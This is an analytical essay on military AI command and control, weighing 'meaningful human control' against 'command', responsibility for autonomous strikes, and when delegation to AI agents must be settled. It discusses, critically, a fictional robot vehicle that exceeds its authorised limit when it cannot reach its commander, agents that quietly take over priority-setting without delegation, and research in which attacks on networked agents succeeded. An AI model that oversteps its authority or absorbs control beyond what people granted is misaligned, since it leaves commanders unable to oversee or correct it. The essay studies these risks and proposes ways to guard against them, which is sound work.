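America's allies use similar phrases. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares several of them.

| Source of the wording | Key phrase | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon policy, under revision |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Defence ministry policy |
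| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Agreed principles |
| Australia, March 2026 | Lawfulness, values-based principles and "proportionate controls" | Defence policy |
| UN expert talks | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Wording under discussion |

None of these phrases specifies when a person must approve an attack. A related British document does refer to "meaningful human control", but says that forces achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement", without specifying how much involvement is required. Australia's policy commits the country to legal reviews of new weapons. According to The Cove, the policy does not yet set a standard for commanders to apply to a target that an AI system has recommended.

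In the article's hypothetical case, it is 2:47 a.m. and an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, based on 16 hours of work by analysts the officer has never met. The officer asks the legal adviser whether the Australian standard or the ally's applies, and must then improvise a way to check the target. According to the article, Australian commanders working in coalitions in practice follow whatever standard the partner built into the tool. If so, the designers of a shared targeting system may influence a strike more than Australia's written policy does.

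The article suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime. An operator could read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data before the commander approves anything. Riskier strikes could require a second officer's agreement. The article also recommends a new legal review when a supplier updates the model, since the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the first review.

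Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. Many have argued for "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues point out that the talks' expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", which states that want tighter limits prefer. "Context-appropriate" leaves states free to disagree about how much of either is enough.

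The group had until 2026 to draft elements of an agreement without deciding what legal form it should take. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules, but again did not decide whether they would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. By March 2026, about 30 countries had called for an outright ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.

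### Control or command?

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. From earlier research, they take four conditions that most definitions share:

1. The operator has the training and information to make a sound decision.
2. The operator can change or stop the system's action, with enough time to understand what is happening first.
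3. Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably.
4. Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

They object mainly to the second condition. Constant oversight needs a link that an opponent can jam, and it can take away the speed that made the machine useful. They propose *meaningful human command* instead, in which the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the purpose within those limits. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who compared a commander's instructions to the directives that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

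The proposal depends on machines being able to do what mission command requires of subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce the "Yes and No" verdicts from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army. The table shows these verdicts as "partly". Hepworth and colleagues' own answers are more favourable.

| What a subordinate must do | Can a machine do it? Bunker | Can a machine do it? Hepworth and colleagues |
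|---|---|---|
| Accept risk | Yes | Yes |
| Work within the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Carry out mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Use disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside set limits |
| Share an understanding of the problem | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Trust the commander and be trusted | No | No |

They argue that a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They think one-way confidence may be enough. Some of their other answers seem generous. They answer "yes" for shared understanding, which is premature because they concede that researchers have not yet measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding in such a team. A machine can also calculate a risk more exactly than a tired officer, but it has nothing to lose if the outcome is bad.

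The revised answers rest largely on a fictional story about a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds only 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to ask for guidance, finds that its message has not gone through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives.

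In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the vehicle went beyond its limit because it could not request permission, and the commander could approve the detour only afterwards. They present this as disciplined initiative, and a good sergeant might have done the same, but an armed aircraft with the same rule would gain more freedom to attack when nobody could call it back. The story also cannot test the idea, because the writers decided both how competent the machine was and how the commander reacted.

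The intent a commander sets beforehand may not cover the situation that arises. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still applies to each individual tank, and who would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully.

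At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes. If the formation split up soon after the reconnaissance, its tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The swarm might find other vehicles there, including ones the commander never considered.

A careful commander could add an instruction to stop if the formation breaks up, but only if someone foresees that possibility. A general instruction to stop when in doubt would cover more cases. It would suit the attack on the tanks, which can usually wait, but not the defence of the ship, where doing nothing may let the missile hit.

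Meaningful human control and meaningful human command both allow a machine to move without a person steering each movement, and both set limits on it. They differ most over a machine that loses its link in the middle of an attack. A strict supporter of control would want it to stop, because nobody can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues would let it carry on if the commander's intent seems to allow it. Their case is persuasive for evacuation, and for defence against missiles in an area without civilian traffic. It is weaker for attacks on vehicles or buildings, because the facts on which the commander based the approval can change before the machine reaches the target.

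### Who answers for one engagement?

Suppose the admiral authorises the uncrewed aircraft to attack any low, fast contact without a friendly signal, within a set area and until 18:00. At 16:42 the aircraft loses its link, and a minute later it shoots down a small civilian jet that has strayed from its corridor. Several people made choices that led to the shootdown.

| Who or what | Choice | Fact that could put them at fault |
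|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, thresholds and what to report from tests | Knew the software confused small jets with missiles and hid it |
| Reviewing officials | Whether the tests were good enough | Approved the aircraft despite a failed test |
| Admiral | Area, time limit and conditions for attack | Knew that civilian flights often crossed the area |
| Operator | Switching on the attack mode and supervising it | Ignored a fault warning before the link failed |
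| Machine | Which contact met the conditions | None, because it cannot be at fault |

The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. The White House similarly defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes machines. But from 16:42 the operator could not have stopped the aircraft, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for failing to intervene after that, though not for ignoring an earlier warning.

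The admiral has to answer for the delegation in any case, but has not necessarily broken the law. The doctrine of *command responsibility*, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to act to prevent and punish their subordinates' violations. It fits badly here because a machine cannot commit a crime. A court would more likely ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have set those conditions in that area. A commander who set them without asking about civilian traffic would have a much weaker defense than one who asked and was given a wrong answer.

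American law often protects the developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court barred many design claims against military contractors when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It may be hard to say what counts as a "reasonably precise" specification for a trained model.

A developer may also have little control after delivery. In early 2026, as Liang recounts, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In its memorandum, the White House has since told agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend. A company that can neither limit nor stop its software in service can fairly claim that responsibility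 for how forces use it has passed to the government, but the company remains responsible for what it built and what it disclosed.

It is also possible that none of the facts in the last column is true, and that everyone acted reasonably but the passengers still died. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap because people make decisions all the way to the point of deployment. They are right that somebody can always be required to explain what happened. But a criminal court must find that a particular person did wrong, and several small, reasonable choices may not amount to a crime by anyone. The state can still compensate the families. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability.

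### Authority that can only shrink

Tracing responsibility is harder when a machine passes part of its task to another machine. One remedy is to let each delegation keep or narrow the authority it came from, but never widen it. Computer-security engineers call this *attenuation*. In 2014, Google researchers described access tokens called "macaroons", whose holders can add restrictions before passing them on but cannot remove any. Rules of engagement already follow a similar principle, because a subordinate's rules must comply with the superior's.

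In the missile scenario, the chain might look like this.

| Delegation | Permitted targets | Distance from the ship | Expires | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral to early-warning crew | Cruise missiles and drones | 60 km | 20:00 | 6 |
| Crew to battle-management software | Cruise missiles | 40 km | 19:00 | 4 |
| Software to one uncrewed aircraft | Cruise missiles | 40 km, northern half only | 18:00 | 2 |

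If the software issued an order allowing the aircraft to attack drones as well, the aircraft's own controls should reject it, because the software never had that authority.

Limits on quantity need more care than limits on place or time. If the limit is four interceptors in total and the software tells each of three aircraft that it can use up to four, each order is within the limit, but together the aircraft could fire 12. The software has to divide the four among the aircraft and keep count. Limits on the type of target also have a loophole. An aircraft that may attack only cruise missiles, but also decides what counts as one, could attack a jet by mislabelling it. The limit therefore works better if a different system, or a person, identifies the target.

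A strict version of the rule would have stopped the robot vehicle at the fallen tree, because nobody had authorised a 7% detour. The commander could have avoided this by deciding at the start that the risk was worth taking and allowing detours of up to 10% if the link failed. The vehicle's authority would then not have widened during the mission.

Each delegation also needs a record of who gave it, who received it, its limits and when it expires. Otherwise an investigator could find that the aircraft had permission to fire but not who gave it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents in general. Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. The paper proposes registering every agent to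 an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal terms as it works. It also calls for a way to revoke an agent's authority. For an aircraft, this would work only while the link was working.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) would set a similar requirement for Brazil's armed forces. An agent could act only on instructions from an authenticated source in the chain of command, and would log those instructions for later inspection. This is partly a defence against deception. In research the paper cites, attacks on groups of communicating AI agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards.

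The proposal also sets different permissions for four kinds of work. Administrative agents would have the most freedom to search and combine data, as long as they produced only reports. Strategic agents could prepare analyses for generals and the defence ministry. Operational agents could propose courses of action, which the commander of the operation would have to approve. Tactical agents might see a ship's or aircraft's sensor data in real time, but could only raise alerts and make suggestions. Anything that affected a weapon would stay under direct human control.

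This gives Brazil's forces a fixed point at which a person must approve, which the American directive lacks. Responsibility is also easier to trace, because a named person orders each shot. But the rule would also prohibit the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot if those systems used such agents. A crew facing several missiles with ninety seconds to impact would have to approve every interceptor, and might give each approval no more thought than the hurried reviewer gives a list of targets.

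Braga and colleagues have not built the system. They suggest testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring how long people take to approve its suggestions and how often they overrule them.

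## Must delegation be settled before AI makes decisions across a network?

Braga and colleagues propose fixing what each agent may do before Brazil's forces switch it on. A broader claim is that a force must settle its delegation before AI can make decisions across a network of ships, aircraft and headquarters. Nobody seems to have argued for exactly this claim, but several people have made similar arguments.

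Among the Australian sources, Commodore Michael Turner, then head of force exploration at the Department of Defence, comes closest to saying that delegation must be settled first. At a 2021 seminar on integrating new machines into a force that already links its aircraft and ships, he said Australia could design systems to exploit autonomy "with the foundations of data trust and command control in place" (Laird 2021, *Next Generation Autonomous Systems*). He therefore put command and control ahead of autonomy, but he did not say that commanders had to delegate anything. A highly centralised headquarters could also meet his condition.

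David Kumashiro, then a US Air Force general, was more concerned with units that lose contact. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) quotes him as saying that people must understand their authorities so that cut-off units can still act. They would need that understanding by the time the link fails, which may be long after the AI arrives. The closest theoretical work is Alberts's *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (2017), which calls on armed forces to consider explicitly which decision rights they are giving to machines, now and in future.

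The answer depends on what "before" means. It could mean that delegation is logically required, that law or policy requires it, that people must practise it among themselves first, or only that it comes earlier in time.

### Four meanings of "before"

Logically, very little has to be settled before a machine makes decisions across a network. A decision right is a recognised authority, so a machine cannot hold one until somebody recognises it, but the machine's choices can take effect without that recognition. If an engineer gives a program access to the system that assigns aircraft, the program can reassign them regardless of what the admiral intended. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander has authorised it. Somebody must have given it the tools, but possibly without anyone having thought about delegation.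 One could reply that giving a program access is itself a kind of delegation. Delegation would then always come first, but a commander would not have to do anything to ensure that it did.

Law and policy require more, though less than the claim suggests. The Pentagon's directive requires senior review of most new autonomous weapons, but passing that review does not require allocating every decision in a network. For navies, the law of the sea also defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. At the Australian seminar, the legal scholar Rob McLaughlin asked whether an autonomous vessel could qualify, but he did not think the question was holding up development yet. Even on a strict reading, the vessel's commander would not have to delegate. One officer ashore could approve every action of every vessel, although the navy would still have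 to explain how a vessel with nobody aboard meets the crew requirement.

Practice in delegating may help a force use AI, but a force can clearly use some AI without it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western forces may be particularly well placed to use AI because they have long decentralised decisions. This is plausible, since an officer who has spent years writing limits for subordinates has some preparation for writing them for software. But if mission command were a precondition, Russia should be much further behind Ukraine in uncrewed systems. *Mission Command Multi Domain Littoral Environment*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, reports that many analysts credit Ukraine's resistance partly to its army's greater ability to adopt mission command, yet CSIS counts both countries as leaders in uncrewed systems.

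In practice, armed forces have let machines make decisions before settling how to delegate them. American commanders were still changing who could fire Patriot, and when, almost twenty years after the Army introduced it. Alberts noted in 2017 that forces had already been routinely giving decision rights to machines.

Settling delegation first could still be good advice, even if it is not necessary. A force that does so might use AI more safely or benefit more from it.

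### The case for settling delegation first

Alberts argues that anyone who designs an autonomous system is delegating decision rights, and that armed forces do not understand the consequences well. He applies this to robots and to ordinary software inside a network. Commanders often cannot override such software while it is running, even though people have usually thought of it as having little autonomy because it follows fixed rules.

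The kind of override a commander wants also affects what the rest of the network needs. On Alberts's scale, a fully autonomous machine has no override, so nobody has to monitor it, but it needs extensive access to information. If people may step in only under certain conditions, somebody has to watch for those conditions. If they may step in at any time, somebody has to watch continuously, which requires a continuous link. A navy that buys radios before deciding what overrides it wants may therefore buy unsuitable ones.

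Software built around a headquarters can fix who decides in much the same way. Suppose a company builds a fleet's battle-management program so that every proposed interception goes to one approval screen at fleet headquarters. The programmer who designed it this way probably did not think of it as a decision about delegation. A year later, the admiral wants the early-warning crew to approve shots against cruise missiles. The admiral can sign the order in a minute, but the crew cannot use its new authority until engineers give it an approval screen, make its displays show how many interceptors each ship has left, and change the ships' launchers to accept its orders.

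AI agents make the problem harder because they can move decision rights while they work. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system keeps plans consistent between the senior and junior headquarters in a campaign. When the situation changes, it reorders priorities at one level, which sends new tasks to the levels below. Adjusting a plan as events unfold is part of control, so the system has taken over some control of the campaign without any commander delegating it. Its changes are also hard to judge from outside, because a new priority looks the same whether the system has responded to good intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent.

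In another scenario, allies connect their national systems to a shared coalition program. The connection is formally a technical one, but it changes which staffs exchange information without any national authority having a say. A system's memory can also shift influence. A system that maintains the shared picture from one watch to the next may pass on its own inferences mixed with real observations. The officer coming on duty cannot tell them apart, and because nobody has changed the software, no rule requires a new test.

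Richard and colleagues arrived at these scenarios by reasoning rather than observation. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents and interviewed about a dozen experts, but they ran no tests on agents. Even so, the scenarios give a good reason to write down who decides what before agents are deployed. A headquarters with no record of who should set priorities is unlikely to notice that software has started to set them. Human organisations already miss similar changes. Alberts reports, from case studies and anecdotes, that when a force has drifted into a different way of working, commanders and their staffs usually believe the one they chose is still functioning as intended.

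The same scenarios are a reason not to settle delegation only once. If agents shift decision rights as they work, an allocation agreed in January may be wrong by June. A force would need to keep checking its allocation and perhaps prepare more than one. Alberts describes experiments in which a NATO research group found that no single approach to command and control was always best, but that having two well-chosen approaches was almost as good as having three or more. If that result carries over to forces with AI, a fleet might manage with one allocation for when its links work, another for when they fail, and a clear rule for switching.

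The last argument for settling delegation first is speed. In *The Power of the Edge*, Bray and McLean argue that a system built to wait for central permission has already lost the initiative. Their example is a squad of soldiers facing a hundred cheap drones. In DASH 2, people took about 16 minutes to produce options, and software took about eight seconds. Suppose headquarters then takes ten minutes to approve an option and a local commander takes one. Local approval would cut the total from about 26 minutes to 17 when people produce the options, and from about ten minutes to about one when software does.

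| | Headquarters approves | Local commander approves |
|---|---|---|
| People produce the options | 26 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Software produces the options | 10 minutes 8 seconds | 1 minute 8 seconds |

The software alone makes the whole process about 2.6 times faster, and delegation alone makes it about 1.5 times faster. Together they make it about 23 times faster, so a force that buys the software but keeps the old approvals misses most of the possible speedup. This is a reason to make both changes, but it doesn't show that delegation must come first. If the force could make only one change this year, the software would save more time.

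Commanders can also settle authority and still get it wrong, as they did in 2003 when they put Patriot's launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. A force that settles delegation first has to do so in the machine's settings as well as in its orders.

### Tools that make delegation safer

Some writers would introduce AI first and settle delegation afterward. Commanders are often right to make decisions themselves, because a junior officer with a poor view of the battle and no staff may well decide badly. If AI gave that officer better information and workable plans, delegation would become much less risky, and commanders would have a reason to delegate more.

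In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, make this argument for forces under electronic attack. They think the Pentagon should stop trying to build a network strong enough to support a fixed hierarchy and instead change who commands whom according to which links still work. An officer who has lost touch with headquarters might be able to reach two ships, some drones and an army missile battery that have never operated together. The officer could have full authority over them and still not know how to use them.

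Clark and Patt propose two kinds of software for this. The first manages the network and connects the officer to whichever units are within reach, even if their radios differ. Their example is DyNAMO, a program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second suggests plans. Inventing a plan from nothing would probably take too long, so the software would start with a "playbook" of past operations, real and simulated, and adapt the closest match. They expect field commanders to gain autonomy as these tools improve.

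However, they do not want to wait for the tools. They would make mission command the normal method now, instead of a fallback for broken links, partly because China would find it harder to predict many junior leaders making their own choices. They therefore think tools determine how far delegation can go, which is a weaker claim than that tools must come first.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, are more interested in what each officer sees. They cite research which found that people make better decisions as they receive more information, but only up to a point, after which more information makes their decisions worse. They therefore want a great deal of information to flow up from the field and only a little to flow back down. AI would do this in two steps:

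1. In "condensation", software turns raw material such as drone video into structured records. It might link a vehicle to a place, a time and a unit.
2. In "distillation", software agents turn those records into the few facts or recommendations that one particular officer needs.

In one paper's opening example, a Ukrainian captain sees only that an armoured column has stopped three kilometres away, and requests a strike. Analysts at headquarters keep studying the whole front.

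This is nearly the opposite of Galey's advice to give every unit the same picture. Like a radar threshold, the filter determines part of the decision. If it leaves out a column of refugees on the same road because it has classed them as irrelevant to an artillery officer, the captain may request a strike that a fuller picture would have prevented. To use such a filter safely, a force would first have to settle who controls it and what it must never leave out, so to that extent the tools depend on prior delegation.

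Matei and Reed support their case mainly with evidence of speed and compatibility. They report that a targeting task on satellite images that once took 12 hours now takes less than a minute with Maven. Ukraine's DELTA system worked with 15 command systems from ten countries at a NATO exercise in July 2024. These results are impressive, but neither measures whether junior officers received more authority or used it well. Matei and Reed acknowledge that none of the current programmes treats their uneven flow of information as a goal with measurable benchmarks.

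Earlier cases better support the tools-first view. The F-15 pilots in the Link 16 trials did far better with more information, even though their formal authority did not change. The captain of USS Gettysburg had clear authority to fire but an unreliable picture of friendly aircraft, so delegating first did not protect the two jets.

Better tools can also weaken the people they are meant to help. *Who Really Commands* (Laird, 2026) discusses Murielle Delaporte's series of articles on AI and command. Delaporte thinks a section leader who can question a database in ordinary language will act faster and more confidently when out of touch with the commander. But she warns that mission command will wither if instructors keep rewarding officers for following the machine. She wants officers to practise without it, using a paper map and compass. If she is right, tools make delegation safer only for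 people who could already do some of the work without them.

### Working out both together

A third group of writers doubts that either can come first, because nobody can know what to delegate to a machine until they have watched it work. Marcus Hellyer of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took this view at the 2021 seminar. He told Laird that Australia did not yet know how to use the new systems or how their command networks would function, and could not work this out in the abstract. He said it had to experiment, invest and "solve as we go".

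Hellyer compared this to Australia's electricity grid. When a few households put solar panels on their roofs, hardly anyone expected them to matter. By 2020, renewables supplied about 28% of the country's electricity, and in 2021 they briefly supplied more than half. Grid operators had to learn to manage thousands of small generators that switched on and off. The comparison is a useful warning about how quickly a network can change, but armed forces have less room to learn from mistakes in use, because a faulty armed system could shoot someone.

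In a paper that Laird reprints, Arthur Barber, formerly the US Navy's chief analyst, lists questions that forces should work on in parallel with the technology, including who will control each type of uncrewed system and from where. He wants forces to find the answers through exercises with early prototypes, and to have doctrine and policy in place by the time they can field the systems in large numbers. This is probably the most practical version of the claim that delegation must be settled first, though a force under attack may be tempted to go from trials to mass use without settling doctrine and policy.

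Part of the delegation could happen during a mission. Jason Scholz, who ran Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, told Laird he imagined a person giving the machines a goal, the machines replying with what they can do, and the two sides reaching an agreement. The machines would then subcontract parts of the work to other machines within the commander's intent. In a 2018 exercise, one operator at a single workstation controlled 13 semi-autonomous vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and underwater. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a varied group of machines, but it took place in favourable conditions, so it is little evidence of what the machines would agree to under fire.

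The most ambitious proposal of this kind is SYNTHComm, short for Synthesized Command and Control, from two researchers at the US National Defense University. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as AI agents take on more directive roles, they change where, when and how people make decisions. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose building the commander's intent into the software as weights and constraints that shape everything it does, instead of treating authority as a series of approvals. They argue that by the time a machine requests permission for a strike, it has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person has few real choices left.

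In one model, an agent's behaviour is a mixture of slow and fast parts. The slow parts, such as the purpose of the mission, rarely change, while the fast parts are reactions to what has just happened. A weighting function increases or decreases the influence of each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions.

An invented example shows how this might work if the weights multiply the agent's preferences. An uncrewed aircraft is guarding a transport ship when a new contact appears. The aircraft's slow part scores staying with the ship at 10, and its fast part scores chasing the contact at 20. The commander gives the slow part a weight of 1, so staying still scores 10. Near an airline route the fast part gets a weight of 0.2, so chasing scores 4 and the aircraft stays. During a mass raid the fast part gets 0.8, so chasing scores 16 and the aircraft chases the contact.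 Nobody has to approve the change, and the behaviour still reflects the commander's priorities.

The aircraft's decision changes when the weight passes 0.5, so whoever sets the weights has decided when the aircraft will leave the ship. The researchers want to use *fuzzy logic*, which lets a statement be partly true, so that a contact might count as 70% threatening. This suits adjustments of speed or distance, but firing a missile is all or nothing, so somebody has to choose the threat level at which the aircraft fires. SYNTHComm therefore still requires delegation in advance. It moves the commander's decision from the moment of the attack to the moment when somebody sets the weights, and it gives a great deal of influence to anyone who can change them later.

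The article in Breaking Defense gives no trial results, and its mathematics is loose. The same symbol stands for the system's resulting behaviour in the main text and for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. The article also calls for doctrine to define how far people must be involved, which is a form of the view that delegation must be settled first. Its best point is that final approval comes too late to control much, which holds even if nobody builds SYNTHComm.

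The Patriot missile system shows that learning from use can mislead when the next war has different targets. The Army learned to trust Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, then trusted it in 2003 in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Ukraine's self-guiding drones are a better case for learning from use, because operators handed over only the parts of the attack that the software could perform.

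### An AI that lets headquarters direct everything

AI might also make delegation to subordinates unnecessary. The US Army has two reasons for mission command. Subordinates see things that headquarters cannot, and no commander has time to make every decision. Networks have already weakened the first reason, because headquarters can often see what its units see, and AI could remove the second. A program can follow a thousand tracks at once, work out how each unit's move affects the others, and send every captain an order within seconds. It would not leave one missile unengaged because two captains had both chosen another.

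Recentralisation, the return of delegated decisions to higher headquarters, would then give better results in some cases. *Mission Command Multi Domain Littoral Environment* does not make that claim, but it concludes that mission command should be only one of the command styles the Australian Army may choose. This is partly because parts of a joint force depend on each other and because control of some valuable assets cannot usefully be decentralised. Both reasons become stronger as a network grows.

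Critics worry that senior leaders will find central control hard to resist even where it works badly. Matei and Reed warn that better visibility could lead those leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. Defence in Depth's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015) noted that some people already saw technology as a threat to the British forces' way of commanding. It added that people who choose how to carry out their orders feel some ownership of them, which may make units more cohesive. A captain who receives instructions from a machine every two minutes would presumably feel less ownership.

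The bigger difficulty is that the admiral would not be directing everything. Suppose a fleet and its aircraft amount to 200 units, and each needs a new order every two minutes. One officer approving all the orders would have to approve 100 a minute, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is too fast to review them. The software would decide, and the admiral would at most set its goals and stop it when something looked wrong. Most of the authority taken from the 200 captains would have gone to a program. This kind of recentralisation requires more delegation than mission command does, and a commander who thinks of it as keeping control may never set limits on that delegation. Matei and Reed cite a related warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people's tendency to over-trust machines could leave AI systems commanding human teams in practice.

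Central direction also needs communication links. Barber expects capable opponents to contest any connection beyond the line of sight, and Clark and Patt think a force that depends on connecting everything will collapse against such an opponent. A designer could try to get around this by putting a copy of the headquarters program on every ship. If a ship lost its link, that ship's copy would work out what headquarters would have ordered.

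However, the copies might not agree. They would soon be working from different information, and AI agents can reach different answers even from the same information. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give one planning system the same problem and receive different plans, because each step in a long chain of reasoning affects the next. If two ships relied on copies of such a program, each copy could conclude that the other ship was covering the northern missile. Simpler software with fixed rules would be more consistent but less able to direct a whole battle.

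Central control is even harder to justify for automated air defence. With ninety seconds to impact, waiting for a distant program to decide helps a ship only if the program has better information than the ship and the link holds. Recentralisation makes most sense for decisions that take minutes or hours, such as which airfields to attack or how to share out tanker aircraft, but many of those decisions were already made centrally.

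### Bounded functions and open-ended choices

The four views disagree less about narrow tasks than about broad ones. Alberts separates simple decisions, in which the machine chooses among options that people have defined, from complex ones, in which someone must first devise the options. A machine can make a very large number of simple decisions fairly easily but may be unable to make a single complex one. The uncertainty of the situation also matters.

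A *bounded function* is a task with known options, a fixed area and time, and a result that people can check. One example is steering a drone toward a target that an operator has chosen. Delegation must be settled before AI takes on a task like this, but there is little to settle. The force has to decide who picks the target and what the drone does if it loses sight of the target. It does not need a tradition of mission command, a new headquarters or a theory of authority.

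In an *open-ended choice*, the machine helps decide what the options are. A program that coordinates a whole force makes open-ended choices even if every unit has a bounded job. There are more than two billion billion ways to assign 20 units to 20 tasks, one each, so people can't approve every combination beforehand. They can only set limits that any combination must stay within.

| Task for the machine | What people must settle before use | What trials can show |
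|---|---|---|
| Steer to a chosen target | Who chooses it, and what happens if the software loses it | How often it hits the wrong object |
| Fire at incoming missiles | The criteria, the area, and who can switch the mode off | How often it mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles |
| Filter what an officer sees | Who sets the filter, and what it must always show | What officers miss when they rely on it |
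| Reorder priorities across headquarters | Which priorities it may change, and who can reverse a change | How often it misreads the commander's intent |

The middle column gets harder to fill in further down the table. A crew can test whether software stays locked on a truck, but it is much harder to say in advance which changes of priority would be harmless, as the example of the unit protecting the main attack showed. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently support broad claims about how an agent system will behave, but may be able to support narrower claims about a bounded mission as testing methods mature. They also think some of the evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field a system has to stay open to revision, with someone responsible for it and a date when it expires. Delegation-first and joint development therefore both have a role, because commanders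 set the limits and the expiry date beforehand, then widen or narrow the limits based on what happens in service.

A function delegated within limits does not always stay within them. Patriot's task changed when friendly jets filled the airspace, although nobody had rewritten its criteria. Connecting a new sensor, weapon or ally's software to a program over a network can change its task in the same way.

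Current experience comes almost entirely from automating narrow tasks. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but expects software that makes its own decisions from detection to attack, across hundreds or thousands of platforms, to come later. The successes so far therefore do not show that a force can automate a whole network without addressing delegation, and the Patriot accidents do not show that it must allocate every decision before it starts.

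### What would count against each view

Each view makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Settle delegation first | Forces that add AI under their old central rules and delegate later have no more accidents, delays or expensive redesigns than the others |
| Build the tools first | Units get much better information, but their commanders delegate no more, or the units decide no better when they do |
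| Develop both together | Limits that forces adjust through trials fail more often in new conditions than limits they fixed at the start |
| Let headquarters direct everything | Central control does worse than local control under realistic jamming, or officers at headquarters change almost none of the software's orders |

The last observation would show that the software had taken over the decisions that headquarters thought it was keeping.

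An exercise could compare the first three views fairly directly. One group of crews would practise with delegated authority for several weeks and then receive the AI tools. A second group would get the tools first and the authority later. A third would get both in small steps and adjust them as it went. All three would end with the same tools, the same authority and the same total training, so any difference between them would come from the order. A fourth group, with the tools but no delegated authority, would test central control.

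The organisers would have to jam the links and add civilian and friendly aircraft without warning. An exercise with perfect communications and only enemy targets would make central control, and almost any automatic mode, look better than it is. They would also need to repeat the exercise with a different kind of attack, because crews that had learned to trust a machine against ballistic missiles might make mistakes once friendly jets appeared.
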